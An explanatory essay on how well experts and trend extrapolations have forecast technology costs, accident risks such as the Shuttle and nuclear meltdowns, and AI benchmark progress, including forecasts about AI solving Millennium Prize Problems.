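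Each forecast had a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so the actual cost should have fallen outside it about one time in ten. It fell outside the specialists' ranges much more often than outside the models'. The models' median forecasts were also closer to the average observed cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, published by CMCC, a research center that employs one of the researchers. The medians matter because a model can contain nearly every outcome just by giving very wide ranges. When Meng and colleagues compared forecasts for 2030, the models' ranges were generally wider than the specialists'.

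Both methods were too pessimistic about five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is that policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector. If so, the six results are far from independent. They also warn against concluding that models are better in general.

*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that wind costs fell far more in five years than specialists had predicted in 2015. A trend line drawn in 2015 would also have been too pessimistic. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that the cost of electricity from onshore wind recently fell by 35% to 46% per doubling, two to four times the long-term rate.

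Specialists may also avoid forecasts that sound absurd, much as economists may avoid predicting recessions. Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz that "experts risk getting laughed out of the room" for predicting that costs will fall 80% in ten years, even though solar power costs had fallen that much.

### Solar power as a tail outcome

The fall in solar costs was apparently a tail outcome for many specialists, meaning that costs ended up below the 5th percentile of their ranges. Farmer and Lafond noted that individual specialists' ranges for the cost of solar electricity looked narrow compared with those from their own model. Not every group missed the fall, though. Specialists surveyed in 2008 gave probabilities of very cheap panels by 2030 that were broadly similar to the model's.

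An International Energy Agency (IEA) scenario for solar power now looks far too slow, but a forecast that extended the growth trend was far too fast. The IEA scenario, which assumed rapid growth in renewables, had solar panels supplying 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. Farmer and Lafond extended the trend and got 20% of energy consumption by 2027, though they warned that this extrapolation had no good error estimates. By 2025, the world had 2,393 gigawatts of solar capacity (Kizhakedath, 2026, *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010*). At typical output, that would supply roughly a tenth of the world's electricity and a much smaller share of its energy.

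Some specialists were much closer. The research firm BloombergNEF's first-quarter forecasts of new solar installations have averaged about 10% below the actual figure since 2011, according to pv magazine. But these are short-term forecasts, and an error of 10% a year would add up over a forecast spanning decades.

The cost of installing large solar plants fell by 88% between 2010 and 2025, the figure in Kizhakedath's title. Capacity doubled almost six times from around 40 gigawatts in 2010, and the cost fell by about 30% per doubling. By Wright's law, two more doublings would halve the cost.

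The cost of solar electricity has stopped falling for the moment. It was $44 per megawatt-hour in both 2024 (Energy-Storage.news, *IRENA*) and 2025 (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026, *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*). Dardour and colleagues expect further but smaller declines up to 2035. Smaller declines are compatible with Wright's law, since capacity can't go on doubling every two and a half years.

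### Trends that reversed, and trends nobody plotted

Nuclear power plants and solar panels both came into use in the late 1950s, but the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States then rose two- to threefold. Between 2009 and 2019, electricity from new nuclear plants became 26% more expensive while solar electricity became 89% cheaper, according to a chart that Agora Energiewende reproduces.

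A trend line fitted to nuclear power's own costs would have predicted increases. Specialists did worse, underestimating American nuclear costs by about a factor of three for several decades, according to Farmer and Lafond. But in 1960 there was hardly any cost data to fit, and a forecaster who reasoned that new technologies usually get cheaper would have made the same mistake as the specialists.

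Trend lines failed more clearly on coal-fired plants. The plants became much cheaper to build over most of the twentieth century, but the trend reversed around 1980, and a line fitted to earlier costs would not have shown when. Coal itself costs about the same as it did in 1890, after inflation. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) contrasts commodities such as coal with technologies, which the two laws describe.

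Even a trend that has held very well will eventually end, so forecasting from it requires judging when it will slow. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks, which put battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. The market reached that price in 2024. The paper recommends learning curves instead, with costs falling 28% each time production doubles and production growing 60% a year. If that growth continued until 2050, production would multiply about 200,000 times and the price would fall to about 30 cents. The paper forecasts $27, which takes only four more doublings. The judgment about when growth will slow therefore changes the forecast almost a hundredfold.

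It is also hard to know how often trends fail, because researchers mostly study the ones that lasted. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 series and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power. They chose which to drop using the complete series, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Their error ranges therefore describe technologies that kept improving. They got similar results when they repeated the test on random halves of the 53 remaining series, but every half came from the same selected group. They also found little sign of fat tails in the forecast errors, but some of the worst errors may be in the series they dropped.

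Nagy and colleagues included every series they could find with at least ten years of unbroken figures on cost and production. Products that fail early rarely leave such records. Suppose the costs of 100 new products all fall by 10% a year for five years. Half of the products then stay on that trend, while the other half stall and their makers stop producing them. A researcher who tests trend lines only on products with ten years of records will find that the lines are nearly always accurate, even though a new product had only a 50% chance of staying on trend.

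### Specialists looking 20 years ahead

Specialists also predict which inventions will exist, usually in words and without probabilities. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed. A technology counted as existing if anyone in a developed country had built and tested a working system, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally. Partly correct forecasts earned partial credit.

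The forecasts scored 0.76 on average. Those about sensors, computing and communications averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and armor averaged 0.65. In an earlier study of predictions made in 1967 for the year 2000, about 80% of those about computers and communications were right, compared with less than half of those in other fields. Its author suggested that steady trends in cost and capability were already visible in computing by 1967. If so, specialists did best in fields where they could have used a trend line.

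But 0.76 is probably too high. Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available", and they left out predictions that were too vague to judge. They offer no baseline, such as how many of the 81 technologies already existed as prototypes in the 1990s. Most importantly for rare, high-impact events, they didn't count technologies that nobody had predicted, and they acknowledge that this omission could hide a "catastrophic surprise".

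Measured accuracy also depends heavily on the rules for judging forecasts. Kott and Perconti cite a study by Fye and colleagues in which only 14% of technology forecasts more than ten years ahead succeeded. That study counted a forecast as a success only if the event happened close to the predicted year, within six years either way for a 20-year forecast. The military study counted a technology that arrived at any time before the deadline. Kott and Perconti also cite a study in which 13 of 18 predictions by specialists about mental health care proved correct when checked after 30 years. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

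### What a trend line leaves out

A technology that doesn't exist yet has no cost series. Some of the 1990s forecasters predicted swarms of armed drones that could destroy many ground targets, which no price trend would have suggested. CMCC notes that specialists are often the only source of information on emerging technologies.

Specialists may be more useful when forecasters ask them to rate a technology's characteristics rather than predict its costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which specialists rate how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customizing. A formula then converts the ratings into a range of likely cost reductions, based on past technologies. The interview study in Meehl's book divided the work in the same way. In a test of the method on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, 83% to 100%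 of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs. However, the test covered only three technologies, all of which had already succeeded.

Even an accurate cost forecast doesn't show how a technology will affect society. Politics and opposition from established energy companies have slowed the adoption of renewables even where costs fell faster than expected, according to Quartz. Specialists can try to forecast these effects, but there is little evidence on how well they do. The military writers of the 1990s also predicted how armies would fight in 2020, and Kott and Perconti called many of those predictions "exceptionally prescient" but did not score them.

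## Can the risk of an accident that has hardly ever happened be calculated?

When a new kind of machine has no accident record, engineers can often estimate the chance of a disaster from the failure rates of its parts, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. By 1975, for example, no large water-cooled reactor in the United States had melted down, but engineers had decades of records on failures of pumps, valves and pipes.

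The method uses two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens next depending on which safety systems work. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works backward to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. The analyst multiplies probabilities where several things must all fail, and adds them where any one failure is enough.

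### One flood in a fault tree

Imagine a reactor that melts down if its cooling pumps lose all electric power. The power lines fail about once in ten years. The plant has three diesel generators, any one of which can run the pumps, and each fails to start 1 time in 100. If these failures are independent, the yearly chance of a meltdown is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001

or one in 10 million. Now suppose all three generators are in the same basement, and once in 10,000 years a flood cuts the power lines and fills the basement. The chance becomes

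0.0000001 + 0.0001 = 0.0001001

or about one in 10,000, a thousand times higher. A fourth generator in the basement would hardly change this, but moving one of the three uphill would cut the risk about 90-fold.

In March 2011 a tsunami disabled nearly all the backup generators at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several safeguards at once. This makes a severe accident more likely than it would be if the safeguards failed independently, just as errors shared across polls make a large miss more likely in election forecasts.

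### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, written for the official investigation, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. If management had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

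| Source | Chance of losing a Shuttle, per flight |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers | about 1 in 100 |
| Actual record, 1981–2011 (2 losses in 135 flights) | 1 in 68 |
| NASA's later recalculation, first flight | 1 in 12 |
| NASA's later recalculation, third-last flight | 1 in 90 |

The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights was 39% if the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was right, and less than one in a million if management's figure of 1 in 100,000 was right. Two accidents are enough to discredit management's figure, but not to show whether the engineers' figure was exactly right.

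The recalculation comes from *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), which used what NASA had learned in 30 years of flights to estimate how dangerous the earlier ones had been. The table's two figures appear in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015). They suggest that even the engineers were much too optimistic about the first flights. But an early version of the recalculation, reported by the space news site collectSPACE, put the risk per flight at 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16. At those odds, NASA had only a 7% chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger's last without a loss, so either NASA was lucky or hindsight made the recalculation too pessimistic.

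The engineers' judgment was clearly better than the official figure, but it also agreed with a simple count. Louis Ullian, a safety officer, had reviewed nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets like the Shuttle's boosters and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each Shuttle used two boosters, which doubled the risk. This kind of expertise consists of choosing a sensible reference class and adjusting its failure rate modestly for known differences.

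NASA's managers rejected the count, reasoning that because the Shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (Jones) describes an earlier study that found a booster failure rate of about 1 in 40. NASA replaced that rate with an "engineering judgment" of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000.

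Working closely with the hardware wasn't enough to produce a good estimate. NASA's management put the chance of a Shuttle main engine failure at 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. The two lowest estimates came from NASA's management and the manufacturer, which had the most to gain from a low number.

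Formal analysis had also failed NASA before. According to Jones, an assessment during the Apollo program put the chance of success below 5%, and NASA's administrator stopped such work because he feared the numbers "could do irreparable harm". Apollo landed six crews on the Moon without losing anyone in space. The estimate was probably far too pessimistic, although Jones believes alarm about the risk helped make Apollo safe.

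### What a clean record proves

Before the Challenger accident, NASA officials treated successful shuttle flights as evidence of safety. On some of those flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints. Because the erosion was only a third as deep as a ring could withstand in a test, officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the rings weren't supposed to erode at all, and compared the reasoning to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

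A simple formula shows how little those 24 flights could prove. If each flight has a chance p of disaster, the chance of n flights without one is (1 − p)^n, which is roughly e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after n trials with no accident, we can say with 95% confidence that

p < 3/n

This is called the rule of three. For 24 flights the limit is 12.5%, so the record was compatible with losing a Shuttle on one flight in eight. Bringing the limit down to management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 flights without a loss, or about 820 years of daily launches. The formula assumes that every flight carries the same risk, but Challenger's last launch was in unusually cold weather, which stiffened the O-rings.

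### Nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, was the first full assessment of this kind for reactors. It put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), with an uncertainty of about a factor of five in either direction. American reactors of the type it studied had run for only about 200 reactor-years, without a melt. By the rule of three, that record sets an upper limit of 1.5% a year, 300 times the calculated risk, so nearly all the reassurance came from the calculation rather than from operating experience.

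The commission then asked outside experts to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that its margins of error were "greatly understated". They blamed poor data, bad statistics and the study's treatment of failures with a common cause.

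Their clearest example is the chance that three neighboring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail. One rod had about a 1 in 10,000 (10^−4) chance of failing. If the rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 10^−12. If 1% of single failures have a cause that disables all three, it is 10^−6. The study took the geometric mean of these two answers, 10^−9. As with the dam forecasts, the geometric mean gives a lot of weight to the lowest number, even though nobody had reason to believe that the failures were fully independent. A plain average would have been about 500 times higher.

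Lewis and colleagues also reported that a shutdown system had failed during a test at an American-designed reactor in Germany. From this one failure in 659 reactor-years, they estimated that such a system would fail about 6 of every 100,000 times it was needed, four to five times the study's figure. A single failure isn't enough to establish a rate, but it is better evidence than an average of two guesses.

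They still considered fault trees and event trees the best tool available, especially for finding weak points. They complained that the regulator was paying too little attention to small leaks and human errors, which the study had identified as important risks. Six months later, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open and leaked cooling water. Operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The study had identified this kind of accident as a risk, even if its overall probability was unreliable. The regulator had already disowned that probability in January 1979, according to a statement quoted by the anti-nuclear group WISE International.

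Later experience suggests the 1975 estimate was too low, but not wildly so. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) count three core-melt accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the 1975 estimate of one per 20,000 and just within its stated margin. If the 1975 estimate had been right, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 4%.

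The result depends on which accidents are counted. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, and counting each one gives five meltdowns, or 1 in 3,000, which is outside the margin. Chernobyl, on the other hand, could be left out, because it was a Soviet design that the study didn't cover. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the true risk in 1975 may have been as much as ten times the estimate, because two of the accidents happened in the first 4,000 reactor-years. But a count that stops soon after an accident tends to exaggerate the rate.

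### "Newer designs are safer"

The industry disputed the review. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which defends earlier work by the power companies' research institute, argued that the 1975 figures were most likely too high and at worst too low by a factor of less than 4. Judging by the worldwide record, they were too low by a factor of about 4.

The industry also replies that reactors have changed. The 1975 study warned against applying its figures to the reactors of 2000, since technologies usually become safer with experience. WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments* cites makers' estimates of one core-damage accident in 1.6 million reactor-years for the French EPR and about one in 2 million for the American AP1000. Confirming the EPR's figure by the rule of three would take 4.8 million reactor-years without an accident. A world fleet of 400 reactors,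 all of them EPRs, would need 12,000 years to accumulate that many.

Experience with rockets partly supports the industry. Benjamin and colleagues found that the risk of losing a new launch vehicle typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers fixed each fault after it appeared. But the improvement may come only after a disaster. Hamlin found that the Shuttle became hardly any safer during its first 25 flights. Changes can also add risk. A new way of applying foam to the Shuttle's fuel tank increased the estimated chance of losing the crew by about 80%.

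New designs also have faults that nobody has discovered yet. Benjamin and colleagues compared the total early risk of four launch vehicles with the risk from known faults. The total was about 10 times the known risk for the Soviet Soyuz family, 5 times for the Shuttle and 3 times for the American Atlas. The two were about equal for Delta, which engineers had developed from an older rocket by replacing its unreliable parts. These ratios give a base rate for errors in risk assessments, though four vehicles are a small sample. They suggest multiplying the calculated risk of a completely new design by several times.

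Better data can reduce the problem for causes, such as fires, that occur often enough to be counted. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Finding practical solutions with feedback, collaboration for safety assessment database projects* describes an international database that now has records of more than 600 fires from over 11,000 reactor-years.

### Accidents that leave nobody to count them

The record of past accidents includes Challenger and Chernobyl, but it could never include a disaster that killed everyone, whether caused by an asteroid or AI, because nobody would be left to record it.

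If a million inhabited planets each had a 50% chance per century of a disaster that killed everyone on the planet, about 1,000 would still have people after ten centuries. Historians on those planets would all find ten centuries without a disaster and conclude from the rule of three that the risk is below 30% per century. The rule should be wrong for only about 5% of the people who use it, but here it is wrong for all of them, because no one survives on the other planets to record a disaster.

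Our own survival through 24 trials is therefore weaker evidence of safety than 24 safe Shuttle flights. Philosophers disagree about how much weaker, and some argue that our existence is a reason to think that worlds like ours tend to last. Other evidence, such as craters on the Moon, avoids this problem because it records large impacts whether or not anyone on Earth survived.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

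For some feared accidents, there is no past record to study and there are no parts for engineers to test. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened in 2008, critics worried that its collisions might create something that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that any such figure assumes there is no mistake in the reasoning behind it. Allowing for one gives

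risk = (calculated risk × chance the reasoning is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance it is flawed)

In their example, a report calculates a risk of one in a billion, the chance of a serious flaw is 1 in 1,000, and the risk if there is a flaw is also 1 in 1,000:

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The risk is now about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possible flaw, so lowering the calculated risk to one in a trillion would barely change the total. The same correction would hardly affect a calculated risk of 10%.

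The 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though such mistakes can kill. A safety calculation with correct arithmetic can also rest on a bad model or a false theory.

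There is no such evidence for the other number, the risk if the reasoning is flawed. Retractions are evidence of how often papers contain serious mistakes, but not of how often a disaster follows a mistaken safety argument. If that risk is one in a billion too, the correction disappears. The argument is therefore a good reason to distrust 10^−40, but we can't use it to calculate the right figure.

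One objection is that a mistake could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues answer that when the calculated risk is this close to zero, nearly any other value is higher. Another objection is that some chance of error will always remain. They reply that a second, independent argument can reduce that chance. If that argument also has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk drops to about two in a billion.

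Physicists had a second argument that the collider was safe. Cosmic rays have been hitting dense stars at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. But this argument relies on some of the same physics as the first, so one false theory could undermine both. If a tenth of the flaws in the first argument would also ruin the second, the risk is about one in 10 million, some 50 times higher than if the two arguments were independent.

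## How well were the surprises in AI progress foreseen?

AI companies publish new test results every few months, so researchers can score forecasts about AI far sooner than estimates of reactor accidents. The first large batch of AI forecasts came from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters and half were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Hadshar, who co-wrote an account of the tournament, describes a four-stage process meant to reward persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts.

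The tournament is best known for its estimates of the risk of human extinction, but participants also made short-term forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
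|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Superforecasters gave three of the four outcomes a probability below 10%, but experts gave only the Olympiad gold a probability that low. Even the experts had expected the gold in 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight*. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025.

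These numbers are probably weaker evidence for the experts than they look, because better language models produced all four results. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 for all four together, and the experts' about 1 in 500, so the evidence would favor the experts by a factor of 65. But if any AI able to win Olympiad gold would also reach the other three scores, the chance of all four is the chance of the gold. The superforecasters put that at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%, a factor of less than 4. Since the four results are so closely linked, the true factor is probably much closer to 4 than to 65.

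Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse than both, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts.

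Individual participants nevertheless did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median forecast may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but it was no better than the trend rule. This is partly the "always no" problem again, since many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

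The forecasters made the opposite mistake on green technology, where they overestimated progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

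The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about green technology. The AI experts may have known something the superforecasters didn't, or specialists may tend to be optimistic about their own subject, and AI happened to be the one where optimism was more accurate. Forecasters may not always have underestimated AI progress, either. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had overestimated the pace of progress.

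### Enthusiasts did well on test scores and badly on money

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast how AI would progress that year. The 421 who took part had mostly heard of the survey through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so this was a very bullish crowd. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the median forecasts with the results:

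| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

This is a good record for such a fast-moving subject, and two of the five forecasts were almost exact. The forecast for Cybench was off by 20 points. Based on the reasons respondents gave, Epoch AI suspects that some of them focused on the tasks' difficulty instead of extending the trend, and that others expected companies to keep quiet about high scores because hacking skill looks dangerous.

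Respondents did worse on revenue. Their median forecast was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting total of $4.7 billion that included an out-of-date number for OpenAI. The real total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, when it actually grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

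Respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", which it did. This is more relevant to rare, high-impact events than a test score is, but it is only one question.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to predict higher scores than those who expected them later. A little surprisingly, the two groups were about equally accurate. The survey's benchmark questions asked for a best guess, not a probability, so the answers don't show whether anyone had considered the actual results possible but unlikely.

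### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys more than 330 computer scientists, economists and other specialists, along with 60 superforecasters. Outcomes exceeded several of the panel's forecasts almost immediately.

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

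Progress expected to take five years had arrived within weeks, but a reader commented on the post that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers and 14% means about two. The experts also disagreed with one another and with the superforecasters, a quarter of whom predicted at least 60% by 2030.

AI's "time horizon" also came close to the panel's year-end forecasts within weeks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, while people were still answering, METR measured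 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The AI Digest survey and the LEAP panel both forecast scores on FrontierMath, so the two groups can be compared. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls joining the LEAP panel in August 2025 and forecasting a score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The newsletter readers in the AI Digest survey were right about the end of 2025, while most of the leading specialists on the LEAP panel, with more than half a year of extra information, expected a lower score than that for the end of 2026. This is only one benchmark, but it suggests that eminence and a good record in geopolitical forecasting helped less here than close attention to AI test scores.

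### Were company leaders the best forecasters?

Todd's October 2026 review covers the previous 18 months and ranks the forecasters. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The leaders of AI companies came closest and were only slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they promised within six months would arrive in six to 18 months.

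In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters clearly expected slower progress than the experts did. On the LEAP panel, the difference is much smaller and sometimes reversed. Superforecasters' median forecast for the time horizon was slightly higher than the experts', and they expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. In the wave that included the coding test, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups usually agreed, and that when they disagreed, the experts tended to expect more progress.

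The ranking of company leaders is more doubtful. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and marked four as missed. The misses included Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The only correct prediction was the Olympiad gold. Five predictions are a tiny sample, and the site picks the most prominent ones, which are probably bolder than the forecasts the same people use for internal planning.

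The two verdicts differ partly because the site grades a forecast by its date, while Todd asks how late it was. If a leader predicts that something will take six months and it takes 18, the forecast was too fast by a factor of three. A superforecaster who predicts four and a half years is too slow by the same factor, but looks much worse because the error is three years instead of one. Still, some of the panel's errors were far larger than threefold. For example, the median expert expected one coding score to take five years to reach, and it took weeks.

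A period of rapid progress also favors the highest forecasts, whatever the reasons for them, much as the Democrats' win in 2026 favored the most confident model. Company leaders have predicted fast progress in slow years as well as fast ones. Most of them gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a penalty for their misses.

AI companies have an obvious interest in forecasting imminent breakthroughs, because such forecasts help them raise money and hire people. But they also have a real advantage over outsiders, because they see unreleased models months before the public does and their spending affects how quickly the forecasts come true. Eighteen months of good results isn't enough to separate the effects of the incentive and the advantage.

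Anthropic's official prediction of what it calls "powerful AI" by early 2027 will soon provide a harder test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to define what that would mean and put the chance at about 6%. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by then, Todd's six-to-18-month rule would allow a long extension, so it matters that people agree beforehand on when to count the prediction as wrong.

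### Two Millennium Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. Mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, when forecasters began asking whether AI might solve another.

Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would first solve an unsolved mathematical problem of this kind in about 2054. In 2025, the LEAP panel answered a more precise question, estimating the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Problem by certain dates. The median estimate for 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters.

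The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* shows how one of the forecasters, Dan Mayland, arrived at 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He began with the history of the Millennium Problems, which had been around for roughly 100 years on average. One of the seven had been solved, which is not a rapid rate. He found AI's scores on mathematical tests hard to use, because a Millennium Problem takes far longer and deeper thought than a competition question.

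A remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, influenced Mayland most. Hassabis said at the start of 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one. Press coverage later suggested he meant the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Mayland had to decide whether Hassabis was serious, and described this part of the job as being a "bullshit filter". The forecast therefore depended less on a base rate than on how far to trust a specialist with inside knowledge.

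The low figure for 2027 came instead from the question's rules. A problem counted as solved only when the Clay Institute said so, and the institute requires a published solution, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication. A "yes" by the end of 2027 would therefore have needed somebody to publish a solution by the end of 2025, so Mayland could forecast close to zero.

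On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that an idealized fluid that starts out smooth can develop a point where it flows infinitely fast. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents worked for 88 hours, and another AI model took 17 more to put the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Problem, found with the company's AI, Claude. Lean's community certified the proof the next day, according to the newsletter Understanding AI and the community itself.

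AI solved two of the problems before the end of 2026, but the answer to LEAP's 2027 question will still be "no", because the Clay Institute cannot recognize the Navier–Stokes proof before the second half of 2028. Mayland's 2% forecast will have a squared error of 0.0004. A forecaster who foresaw the mathematics perfectly but overlooked the two-year rule and put the chance of a solution at 60% would have an error of 0.36, which is 900 times as large. Todd calls his 7% forecast for December 2027 "woefully off", but if he was answering LEAP's question, it was only slightly too high, since the answer will be "no".

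The 2030 forecasts have the same problem. To count, a solution has to appear in print by the end of 2028 and then win the institute's approval within the time left. The Poincaré conjecture took seven years from publication to recognition. The forecast is really a product:

chance of "yes" = chance of a solution in time × chance of recognition in time

An answer of 20% implied a 40% chance of a solution if the panelist thought that a solution, once found, had a 50% chance of being recognized by 2030. It implied a 20% chance if the panelist thought recognition was certain. The published medians don't show which assumption the panelists made, and Mayland suspected that the question's detailed conditions were lowering the medians.

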